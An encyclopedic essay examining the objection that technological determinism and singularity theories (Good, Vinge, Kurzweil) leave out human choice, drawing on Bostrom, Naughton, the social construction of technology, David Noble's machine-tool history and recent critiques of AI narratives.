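# The objection that technological determinism and singularity theories leave out human choice

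## What the objection says and which theories it is aimed at

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth, usually through artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself, accelerates beyond human control. Some accounts of AI combine the two ideas and hold that machines will overtake human beings because technology is developing in that direction, and that people can only adapt. Critics object that this leaves out human choice. Engineers, investors, governments and customers decide what to fund, build, forbid and use, and critics argue that forecasters who ignore these decisions ignore the causes of what they predict.

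Both names cover several distinct claims, though, and the objection does much better against some of them than against others.

### Technological determinism

In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel divides determinism into two assumptions. The first is that technology develops autonomously, by its own laws, leaving people little or no choice. The second is that its impact on society is deterministic, so a given technology brings given social consequences. He finds both assumptions in Martin Heidegger and in Jacques Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* described technology as a force largely independent of human choices. He also finds them in everyday remarks, such as that the genie can't be put back in the bottle. A determinist view can be hopeful or fearful about the outcome. Heidegger and Ellul feared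 where technology was going, while American advertisers of the early twentieth century sold the public the same idea as a promise of social progress.

A person can hold either assumption without the other. Someone may think that inventions appear regardless of what societies choose, but that societies then decide what to do with them. Someone could also think that societies choose what to invent but not what effects it has. The political theorist Langdon Winner, as van de Poel reports him, held that the atomic bomb by its very nature requires an authoritarian political structure to control its risks. That claim is about the bomb's effects, and it is consistent with the fact that a government decided to build the bomb. A critic who appeals to human choice has to specify which of the two assumptions is mistaken.

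Determinists also differ in how strong a claim they make. Hard determinists hold that technology alone fixes the outcome. Soft determinists hold that technology is the main driver, but that social context affects how people adopt and use it. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist, though scholars dispute whether he was a determinist. Thorstein Veblen, the American economist to whom historians often trace the formal concept, thought that machinery independently influences how people think. Clarence Ayres, an economist who followed Veblen, described technology as a self-generating force that traditional institutions resist and lag behind. The objection from choice applies fully to hard determinism. Soft determinists already grant that people have some say, so the disagreement with them is about how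 much.

### What the singularity theorists claimed

"Singularity" is, if anything, the looser word. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. One of them, a rate of progress that goes to infinity, has few if any defenders, and he complains that critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they took the mathematical term literally. Four statements matter most for the objection from choice.

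The earliest recorded mention of a technological singularity is a single sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is about technology and ways of life in general and does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, in the same paragraph, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value science less and that humanity's interests might change. Von Neumann thus allowed that people might lose interest in the research that was leading to the singularity.

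The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine", in a passage Sandberg reprints, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. This argument is conditional on someone building the first machine, though Good thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. But *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. Good was calling for people to build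 it, which would be unnecessary if it were going to arrive regardless.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern name. He based his argument on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can imagine possibilities and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that an intelligence greater than ours would open a comparable gap, and that human models of the world would then stop working. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

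Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularised a fourth version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that change would become so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly, and he dated this to around 2045 based on a supposed law of accelerating growth.

These are different theses. In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised people for mixing them up. He distinguished accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon beyond which nobody can predict (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If Vinge is right, the forecaster is trying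 to outguess a mind cleverer than his own. If Good is right, self-improving machines will have broken the old trend long before then. People have continued to mix the theses since. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he meant a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's sense than to Good's.

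Of the three theories, accelerating change comes closest to technological determinism, because it predicts the date of the singularity from a curve that leaves out human decisions. The intelligence explosion theory does not need the curve. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight and would not be solved by Moore's law, the long-running trend of ever denser computer chips. The event horizon theory is about what people can know. A writer who holds that nobody can foresee what follows the singularity has little basis for insisting that human choices make no difference to it.

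### Agency, purpose and free will

In this dispute, agency means the capacity of people, alone or through institutions, to choose between courses of action and so change what happens. Intentionality means acting on purpose, though philosophers of mind also use the word for the property by which a thought is about something. People can exercise agency without intending the combined result of their choices. When thousands of drivers each choose the motorway, for example, they can cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted. Superhuman AI could likewise result from the deliberate acts of many people, none of whom was aiming at the overall result. So showing that human choices produce AI does not show that anyone is directing its development.

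Technological determinism is also distinct from the determinism of the free-will debate, which holds that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human decisions. Even if earlier causes settled a student's exam mark long ago, they did so through how much she studied, and she would have done worse had she studied less. An inevitability claim about technology is like telling her that she will get the same mark however much she studies, which philosophers call fatalism. A firm believer in free will could accept such a claim by holding that people choose freely and the technology arrives anyway, while a determinist about physics could reject it. The critics therefore only have to show that different decisions would have led to different technology, which they can do without winning the free-will debate.

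### The argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. The theory predicts an outcome, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, whatever people choose.
2. That outcome depends on what people choose.
3. So the theory is false, or at best incomplete.

The conclusion follows only if "choose" covers the same range of choices in both premises. If it covers any conceivable choice, premise 2 is trivially true. If every engineer on Earth stopped work tomorrow and never resumed, nobody would build superhuman AI, and no singularity theorist needs to deny that. The premise is more interesting if it covers only choices that people might realistically make. A defender of singularity theories can then dispute it by arguing that growth follows a law too robust for such choices to disturb, or that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors.

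Premise 1 deserves as much scrutiny, because "it will happen" is a weaker claim than "it will happen whatever people do". A demographer who forecasts next year's births doesn't leave out human choice, because she is predicting the result of millions of private decisions. Many singularity texts make a claim even weaker than "it will happen". Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, used the heading "If this goes on ..." and asked the audience to assume a few more decades of exponential improvement in computation. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at MIRI, wrote only that humans "may" create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion "may" follow. Neither statement satisfies premise 1. Critics therefore have to check each text to establish whether its author made the unconditional claim.

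There is also a real gap between "false" and "incomplete", which a growth model makes visible. Sandberg reviews one in which the stock of technology, $A$, grows according to

$$A'(t) = B\,[a_K K(t)]^{\beta}\,[a_L L(t)]^{\gamma}\,[A(t)]^{\theta}$$

Here $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $a_K$ and $a_L$ are the shares of each that go into research, and $B$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much existing technology helps to produce more technology. If $\theta + \beta$ is greater than 1, the model can reach infinity in a finite time even with a constant population. The equation contains no decision-maker, but companies and governments decide the two research shares, and if either share falls to zero, technology stops growing. An economist who holds the shares constant leaves these choices unexplained but does not deny them, so a critic can fairly call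 the account incomplete. To call it false, the critic would need to show that the shares will change enough to matter.

### Whether, when, in what form and with what results

A critic who establishes premise 2 must still specify which outcome depends on choice. People's decisions might affect whether advanced AI comes, when it comes, what form it takes, or what results it has.

In its boldest form, the objection says that people can decide whether the singularity comes at all. This is easy to confuse with doubt about whether the singularity is technically possible. Vinge conceded that it might never happen. Some researchers conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the computers of the early 1990s might have been ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of the brain, and hardware progress would level off before closing the gap. Such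 an engineering limit would prove the sceptics about machine intelligence right, but it would not support the claim that people can decide whether the singularity comes.

Predictions about timing need the same care. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A forecaster can miss a date because funders lost interest or because the problem was harder than he thought, and only the first kind of delay is evidence of human choice.

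Singularity writers have left open much about the form a singularity would take. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He urged researchers to take the human-machine route more seriously and suggested projects such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* subdivides Good's idea by what AI improves: software alone, software and chip technology, or those two plus chip production. Developers and chipmakers seem to have at least some choice over which of these jobs they hand over to AI, and how soon.

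The theorists most often make room for choice when they discuss *results*. Good's line about the last invention includes the condition, which Vinge quotes, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The Singularity Institute explained that it did not try to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because if the outcome were predetermined, there would be "no point in trying to intervene". Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban, but he also believed people were free to set the initial conditions. He was a determinist about the singularity's arrival but not fully one about its results, so he already accepted that people can shape what AI does to society.

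### A false theory or a harmful belief

The objection has a factual version, that technological determinism is false, and a political version, that believing it does harm because people who think they have no choice do not use the choices they have. Some critics are more concerned with the political version. The historian David Nye has observed that most historians of technology reject determinism, but that it survives in public life, where it can persuade people that what new technologies do to their lives is out of their hands.

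Van de Poel describes how the harm might come about with AI. Scientists, governments and companies present AI as largely inescapable, then call for large sums of money so that competitors, who will also be spending, do not get ahead. Each party spends because it expects the others to, and this expectation helps bring about the development that everyone had called inescapable. This is plausible, but he does not measure how much of the spending comes from the belief, and firms also invest in AI because they hope to sell it. His argument is weaker when he places Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that AI could end mankind in the same determinist tradition, since a warning is useful only to people who can act on it.

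The two versions call for different evidence. To refute determinism, a critic can look for technologies that people could have built but chose not to. Showing that belief in determinism is harmful requires evidence that the belief changed what people did. Even then, the belief might be true, since a true belief can be discouraging. But if the prophecy is self-fulfilling, the political critic is committed to part of the factual objection too, because a belief can only help bring AI about if AI's arrival, or at least its timing, depends on what people do (premise 2). The arrival of AI on schedule would then be poor evidence for determinism, because the forecast would have been one of the causes.

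## What Bostrom and Naughton wrote about technology and choice

Some people who state the objection cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for a text of 2005, and a writer named Naughton, for one of 2013. Bostrom is a surprising choice, since critics of the singularity have also used him as an example of what they dislike. WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) accused believers in the singularity of a "shocking (and disturbingly outdated) amorality" and used Bostrom to illustrate it. The essay also appealed to human agency, but in a different sense from the objection. It argued that Siri, the quiz program Watson and the chess computer Deep Blue display the intelligence and agency of the people behind them. That claim is about who does the thinking when a machine wins at chess, and it leaves open whether anyone could have decided not to build the machine.

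The 2005 citation could refer to either of two texts by Bostrom. One is his history of transhumanism, the movement to extend human capacities through technology, which appeared in a journal that April. The other is an essay called "The Future of Human Evolution", which the history's bibliography also dates to 2005. He had finished the essay earlier, since a mailing list post from October 2004 (Wilson, 2004) quoted his announcement that he had completed a piece half-written since 2001. The two texts have little in common and bear on the objection in different ways.

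### Bostrom's history of transhumanism

Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the wish to overcome human limits from the Epic of Gilgamesh to the bioethics disputes of his time. He spends about a page on the singularity, quoting Ulam, Good and Vinge and noting that the word now often refers to a rapid transformation by self-improving AI. He does not endorse the prediction, but reports that some transhumanists thought it likely while others thought it more probable that progress in AI would never cause any very sudden change. Bostrom counts himself among those who had given reasons to take human-level AI before 2050 seriously as a possibility, which is a much weaker claim than that it is inevitable.

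Bostrom never objects in the history that singularity theories leave out human choice, even when he discusses a religious version that is open to the objection because it gives history a fixed destination. This version goes back to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that evolution was heading towards a global consciousness. The physicist Frank Tipler extended it to the last moments of a collapsing universe, in which an advanced civilisation might carry out infinitely many computations. Bostrom criticises the idea for mysticism and wishful thinking, and points out that cosmologists now expect the universe to go on expanding, which rules out Tipler's ending.

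Bostrom adds that people should study such large questions soberly, because the answers "might affect what outcomes we should expect from our own technological development" and so, indirectly, which policies make sense. Since policies are useful only to people who have options, he assumes that people can influence the future. But he makes this assumption in a remark about method and does not use it to criticize anyone.

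The same assumption is behind a much stronger passage on criminal law. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi had proposed making inheritable human genetic modification a crime against humanity, because they feared that modified and unmodified people would end up killing or enslaving each other. Bostrom replies that transhumanists deny this is a likely result of genetic therapy. But he accepts that if people become able to create something that could destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, going ahead without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features could count as such a crime. It would be odd to prosecute engineers for this if they had no alternative.

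Bostrom also reports a dispute about giving up technologies altogether. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that people should give up AI, nanotechnology and genetics because of the dangers these technologies would eventually create. Several people replied that bans were unrealistic, would deprive humanity of great benefits, and might increase the risk by driving development underground or into less hesitant parts of the world. Only the claim that bans are unrealistic comes close to denying that people have a choice. A ban could hardly deprive anyone of great benefits unless it worked, at least for a while. A ban that moves research to another country changes who does the work and under what rules, even if it doesn't stop the technology.

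A critic can still find places where Bostrom omits the decision-makers. The clearest concerns molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. If the technology is physically possible, Bostrom writes, the question becomes "just how difficult it will be to develop it" and how long that will take. He moves from feasibility to timing without asking whether anyone will decide to pay for the work, or whether anyone should. This is the omission that the objection describes, though it would be unfair to hang a whole philosophy on one sentence. The same history has a long passage on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, which has been on offer for decades and which hardly anyone has wanted. (Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, so the public had reasons to stay away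 besides a dislike of the idea.)

Bostrom's account of the years after 1945 is more useful to the critics. Nazi eugenics and Stalinism had discredited the idea of building a better world through a centrally imposed vision. Many optimistic futurists had become suspicious of "collectively orchestrated social change" and put their hopes in science and technology instead, as space travel, medicine and computing were advancing quickly. If Bostrom is right, technological progress appealed to them partly because it seemed to make politics unnecessary, which may help explain why some later forecasts include so little politics. However, he offers no evidence that this history shaped any particular singularity theory. He also describes a countermovement. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments would regulate new technologies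 for safety and make them available to everyone.

The copy of Bostrom's 2005 history on his website is a slightly edited reprint from 2011. Its appendix contains the March 2009 version of the *Transhumanist Declaration*, which calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". That line would support the objection, but it comes from a movement's declaration, in a version later than the article, so it cannot be quoted as Bostrom's argument in 2005.

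### Bostrom on evolution without coordination

*The Future of Human Evolution* offers the objection more support, because in it Bostrom attacks the belief that evolution tends inexorably towards higher, more complex and more worthwhile forms of life. If that belief is a mistake, people who expect technology to deliver progress by its own momentum make much the same one.

1. Evolution that nobody steers could go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation.
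2. Those forms need not be ones that people have any reason to value.
3. So a process that looks like progress could gradually eliminate every form of being that people care about.
4. Under certain conditions, the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes the fitness function of future intelligent life.

A fitness function is the rule that links a being's traits to how many descendants or copies it leaves. An invented case shows why people might need to change it. Suppose people can copy human minds onto computers, which is called uploading, and each mind pays for its copies out of its earnings. Some minds spend part of the day on music and friendship, while others work all the time and can afford slightly more copies. If the workaholics multiply just 1 per cent faster per generation, then from equal numbers they will outnumber the music-lovers by about 21,000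 to one after a thousand generations ($1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$). Music becomes rare, though nobody decided to get rid of it. A music-lover who sees the problem cannot solve it by choosing differently, because working harder means giving up the music. A tax on copying by the workaholics could solve it, but only if it applied everywhere, since otherwise they would move to avoid it.

This argument only partly supports the objection. Bostrom denies that the course of evolution is fixed, because he thinks a coordinated policy could change it. But he also thinks that under some conditions only global coordination would work, and the separate choices of individuals, firms or even countries would not change the outcome. A determinist could accept most of this but argue that global coordination is merely conceivable. A critic who relies on this essay needs it to be a realistic option.

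Bostrom calls an arrangement that could do the coordinating a "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, he explains that all possible singletons could solve global coordination problems, and that a world government is only one kind. He adds that a singleton need not be rigid, inefficient or inclined to expand its own powers, as large bureaucracies often are. Still, this may not reassure critics who want citizens to have more say over technology. Humanity would choose as a unit, and how much say an ordinary voter had would depend on how the singleton was organised.

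The essay is also about which beings flourish once they exist, so it doesn't show that people can decide whether superhuman AI arrives. Bostrom's later work supports the objection less on that point. Bostrom (2009) states that most important differences between people today and their forebears "are ultimately related to technology". This is a mild form of the view that technology drives society, especially since he counts methods as well as gadgets as technology. He reports the prediction of a singularity before mid-century as Kurzweil's, not his own. But he has also proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if research does not effectively cease, people will obtain all important basic capabilities that are possible.

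### The Naughton of 2013

The other author is probably John Naughton. Hachette's *John Naughton* describes him as Professor of the Public Understanding of Technology at the Open University and a columnist for the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper. It is unclear which 2013 text the citation refers to, so the Naughton half of the citation doesn't support anything.

The Guardian's *Digital revolution* (2013) may be by Naughton, but an archived copy has no byline. The article appeared on 10 March on the Guardian's website, which also publishes the *Observer*. It attacks the belief that technology is "both unstoppable and benign", and traces this belief to a mixture of technological determinism and neoliberal economics, in which markets decide what happens and the state keeps out. Naughton has also written about determinism and neoliberalism together, and in *Reflections on the revolution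 in automobiles* he says that *Race Against the Machine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, influenced how he thinks about technology. The article shares that book's concern with automation and jobs, but so did many other commentators, including the economist Paul Krugman, whom the article quotes, so the resemblance to Naughton's work doesn't establish who wrote it.

Whoever the author was, the article supports a narrower claim than the objection needs. The author calls for regulation of the big internet companies and complains that online retailers pay very little British tax, but also says that Moore's law is driving the current wave of change and that computing is shaping a new kind of society. The author thus treats the growth of computing power as given and argues about its results, such as what happens to people who drive for a living once cars drive themselves. The author warns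 that the companies will eventually produce a dystopia if governments leave them alone. Someone could agree with all of this and still believe that nobody can prevent a singularity.

In his column *Implications of a new machine age*, Naughton observes that people cope moderately well with gradual change but are "spooked" by tipping points, and he says the same of information technology. This is closer to the singularity theorists' interest in sudden change than to a criticism of them. People who react badly to a tipping point may still have had every opportunity to prevent it.

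### Naughton's explicit case against determinism

Naughton explicitly objects to determinism in *Tech determinism and its consequences*. He defines it as the belief that "technology is what really drives history" and attributes this belief to the "lords of Silicon Valley" and their admirers. He argues that determinism "removes human agency from the picture" because it reduces people to consumers of whatever the industry offers. He argues that it also removes politics, because politics is about how societies make collective choices and determinists hold that there are none to make.

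The point about politics is the more precise of the two. Consumers can bankrupt a company if enough of them choose not to buy from it, but their purchases cannot settle a question that affects everyone at once, such as whether a company may collect data on people who never signed up. Naughton and Bostrom otherwise have little in common, but they agree that some decisions about technology have to be collective. They differ on scale, because Naughton is concerned with what societies can decide through politics, while Bostrom thinks that in some cases only a global policy would work.

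Naughton's reasoning has a gap, though, which his own column *Automation isn’t just about technology* helps to locate. In it he draws nearly the same distinction as van de Poel. He separates the belief in an internal logic, by which machine learning was bound to follow once processing power and data were plentiful, from the belief that technology drives history, which he considers more influential. But someone can believe that technology drives history and still think people decide which technologies to build. The conclusion that there is nothing to choose follows only if the belief in an internal logic is added. Naughton's definition of Silicon Valley's creed leaves that belief out, but his image of technology as a "remorseless bulldozer" reintroduces it.

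Naughton also writes that belief in determinism may explain why technology executives have been so indifferent to the harm their products do. He reasons that people who think they cannot control something will not waste time worrying about it. He is right to say only "may", because executives who profit from a product have a reason to ignore its harms whatever they believe about history. Separating the two explanations would require comparing executives who have the same incentives but different beliefs, and Naughton offers no such comparison with this claim.

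Naughton's column on the consequences of determinism is the best of these texts to cite for the claim that determinists leave out human agency. It is not enough to support the claim about the singularity, because it criticizes a belief about technology in general, held by executives and the politicians who listened to them. A critic who wants to use Naughton's argument against Good, Vinge or Kurzweil has to show that the theorist held that belief too.

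## The critics' case that people, not technology, decide

Naughton's complaint about determinism is a short version of a case that historians, sociologists and philosophers have made since at least the 1970s. They study how machines took their present form, ask who should be held responsible for the results, and warn that citizens who think nobody is in charge will stop trying to take part.

### Bicycles, factories and machine tools

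Much of the historical evidence comes from the social construction of technology, a research programme that explains the form and success of technologies by the choices and conflicts of social groups. Its standard example is the early bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg uses the example to argue against determinism in *Democratic Rationalization*.

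Early riders could choose between two kinds of bicycle. The sportsman's bicycle had pedals attached directly to a very large front wheel, because a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn of the pedals. Anyone who wanted speed needed the tall wheel and had to put up with its instability. The other kind, the "safety" bicycle, had wheels of equal size. It was safer but less exciting, and it suited people who only wanted to get somewhere. It made little sense to ask which was better until people agreed on what a bicycle was for. Pinch and Bijker call this openness "interpretative flexibility". The two kinds coexisted for years, and neither developed out of the other. The tall bicycle now looks like a clumsy early stage of the modern one because the safety bicycle eventually won and later improvements went into it.

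A determinist can fairly reply that the technical facts narrowed the choice over time. Once makers fitted a chain and gears, a small wheel could turn several times for each turn of the pedals, so the safety bicycle no longer had to be slow and even a racer had reason to prefer it. But somebody first had to think the safer design worth improving.

Feenberg divides determinism into two premises, much as van de Poel does. The first is that technical progress follows a fixed track, and the second is that social institutions must adapt to whatever technology requires. He uses the bicycle as evidence against the first. He argues that engineers usually have several workable solutions to a problem, so the choice cannot be made on technical criteria alone, and that people often redefine the problem while solving it. A historian who starts from the finished object sees only the design that survived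 and can easily conclude that there were no alternatives.

He offers the British debate over the Factory Bill of 1844 as evidence against the second premise. Factory owners regarded child workers as a requirement of the machinery. Speaking for the owners, Sir James Graham warned that a shorter working day for women and children would conflict with the period over which owners wrote off their machines, reduce wages, and prove "fatal" in competition with foreign manufacturers. The reformers won their limits, and the predicted catastrophe did not happen. Factory work became more intensive, and children went to school and later started work with skills and discipline that machine designers came to take for granted. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, so this is good evidence that a society can reject a consequence that experts attribute to technology. But the reformers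 wanted to keep children out of the factories and did not propose giving up the machines.

The historian David Noble made a more detailed case, and one closer to AI, about whether the intelligence in a workshop would stay with its workers. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) examines the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate them. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few other firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's motions. Playing back the tape produced identical parts, which multiplied the machinist's skill. In numerical control, programmers bypassed the machinist by turning a blueprint into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded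 instructions.

Noble shows how much the United States Air Force helped numerical control win. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, persuaded the air force of the idea's value in 1949, and three years later engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine. Up to 1953, only one toolmaker had invested its own money. In 1955 the promoters persuaded the air force to change its stockpiling orders to numerically controlled machines, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. The air force then paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on the technology. Toolmakers were competing to meet air force specifications, so they had no incentive to build a cheaper version for everyone else, and the small firms that made up most of the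 metalworking industry struggled to afford the machines.

The air force also wanted a programming language flexible enough to steer a tool along five axes. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, but their senior managers required the new one because their government contracts covered costs and added a profit. Noble argues that this held back simpler alternatives for a decade.

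Noble also thought that numerical control appealed to managers because it took control of the work away from machinists. He developed the study into a book, *Forces of Production*, with a case history of a General Electric plant in Massachusetts. In an exchange over the book, Kuttner and James Fallows both questioned how far the machines took skill away from workers. Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected that the aerospace plants Noble had studied accounted for fewer than 10 per cent of installations, and that small job shops had become the typical users. Fallows admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills the work force. Their objection weakens Noble's conclusion about labour, which may itself be somewhat deterministic about the effects of technology, more than it weakens the case against determinism. If numerical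 control deskilled workers in large bureaucratic plants but not in small shops, then the machines alone did not determine the outcome.

### Who answers for a machine

If people made these choices, others can ask them for their reasons. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes this point when he denies that technology creates itself, since nobody could be held responsible for a machine that did. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, applies the argument to jobs. He writes that managers, not AI, take people's work away when they decide that it would be more profitable to cut jobs, automate or relocate. They decide within laws and economic conditions that politicians can change. Talking about AI as a force of nature hides those decisions, and he adds that the fear of mass unemployment benefits employers who want to keep wages low.

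His best example of a hidden decision is predictive policing, software that uses the types and places of past crimes to forecast where new ones will occur. If its designers also counted the value of the damage, the maps would mark business districts and financial centres as the main hot spots. Someone decided to leave the damage out, and a police officer looking at the map cannot see that decision.

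Rehak limits his general claim, however, to the time before artificial general intelligence (AI with something like the full range of human abilities) exists. Until then, he says, the results of AI systems are primarily the results of design decisions, including random factors and errors. Good's theory is about what happens once it does exist and machines start designing machines. The argument from responsibility therefore fits present companies and their products better than it fits a singularity. Still, the people who built the first such machine would be responsible for what followed, much as someone who sets fire to a field is responsible if the wind carries the fire to a neighbour's barn.

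In a 2015 column carried by GBH, the philosopher Alva Noë accused believers in the singularity of amorality. He objected to Bostrom's proposal, as he remembered it from a radio interview, that people should make sure superintelligent machines have human values. Noë argued that if machines cannot have values, people are only discussing how to make safe appliances. If machines can have values, then they are persons, and imposing human values on them amounts to slavery. That last step is too quick, because parents give their children values without enslaving them. Noë's objection also differs from the complaint that believers in the singularity hide human choices behind talk of machines. He thinks people would be making a wicked choice about the machines, so he assumes, like Bostrom, that the choice would be theirs.

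### Does belief in inevitability breed resignation?

Noble had political reasons for writing about lathes. Joost Rekveld's *roads not taken* reproduces what appears to be a passage from Noble's book, in which he blames an ideology of technology for both "compulsion and fatalism" and an extravagant faith in false promises. He wanted to explain how the machines came about so that readers could imagine different ones.

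MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives a good example of this fatalism. Ann Marsh, writing in *Forbes* about devices that track people's movements, feared they might lead to the world of Orwell's *1984*. She concluded that the thing was practically here and "let the chips fall where they may", without calling for a law or a protest.

Optimists can be just as passive. Issues in Science and Technology's *Just Say No to Tech Determinism*, a review of David Nye's book *Technology Matters*, calls utopianism and doom-saying "the two faces of inevitability". The futurist Jamais Cascio, quoted in Futurismic's *A week in the unnecessary trenches of futurist philosophies*, made a similar charge against posthumanists, who expect technology to turn people into something better, and against those who think it will destroy humanity. Both, he wrote, "tell us to give up".

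According to his reviewer in American Scientist, Nye accepts that large systems gain momentum, which limits what people can change. The United States, for example, could not suddenly abandon the car when so many people rely on it. But the builders of a system rarely foresee everything that people will do with it. France's Minitel, which Feenberg studied, supports Nye's point. The telephone company designed this home terminal to give subscribers access to databases, but many of them used it mainly for anonymous chat in search of company and sex.

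The claim that belief in inevitability causes resignation is harder to establish. In Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary criticises the American senator Bernie Sanders for a video in which he spoke of AI as an outside force acting on society. But in the same video Sanders called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay and for higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. These proposals show that he is not resigned to AI's results, though he may think its arrival is inevitable.

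People who believe that a technology is coming may also hurry to build it first, which is the effect that worried van de Poel. Zachary's example of the atomic bomb points to this reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly achievable in the immediate future, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter helped to start the American bomb project, though Germany, as Zachary notes, never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

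So the belief could make people passive, spur them to regulate, or start a race. Noble, Cascio and Zachary argue from texts and historical cases. Their claim about resignation is reasonable, but this evidence can't show how large the effect is or which response is most common. A fair test would give some people an article that presents AI as unstoppable, give others the same facts with AI's course presented as something people can still decide, and compare how much regulation each group supported.

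### The case against current writing about AI

Recent critics have turned from technology in general to what people write about AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) asked the same questions about one text from each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represented those who fear that AI will cause human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of AI's present harms. One question was whether the text presents AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency.

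Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR are all deterministic. MIRI treats disaster as almost certain without a global halt, Andreessen treats free markets as the only road to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities resist. At least two of these verdicts are doubtful, because MIRI's and DAIR's predictions depend on what people do. A doctor who tells a patient that he will ruin his lungs unless he stops smoking is not a fatalist. MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch", and DAIR holds that people may refuse to build a harmful technology even when it is feasible, so by the study's own question both leave room for agency. Oldenburg and Papyshev do show that each camp recognises very few ways out apart from its own, but that is a different fault from determinism. They also say that Vinge thought machines would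 inevitably surpass human intelligence, although he conceded that this might never happen.

Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four portray AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments are better placed than almost anyone to fund or restrict a technology, so they have less excuse than most for calling it inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they do not know how deterministic ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

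Rehak's paper on AI narratives is also a critical reading by one author, without a systematic sample of texts. He examines eleven common claims about AI, such as that it is autonomous, neutral or able to solve political problems without politics, and finds that they often have little basis in how the systems work and obscure who holds power. His discussion of prediction is the part most relevant to forecasts of a singularity. Rehak argues that past data can support a weather forecast because the weather obeys physical laws, whereas a forecast of social behaviour comes true only if people keep behaving as before. In some cases, fewer than 1% of predictive policing forecasts were accurate. Policing may be an unusually bad case, but it shows that a pattern in past behaviour is not a law. Rehak's account of what language models can do is already out of date, but his argument about prediction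 does not rely on it.

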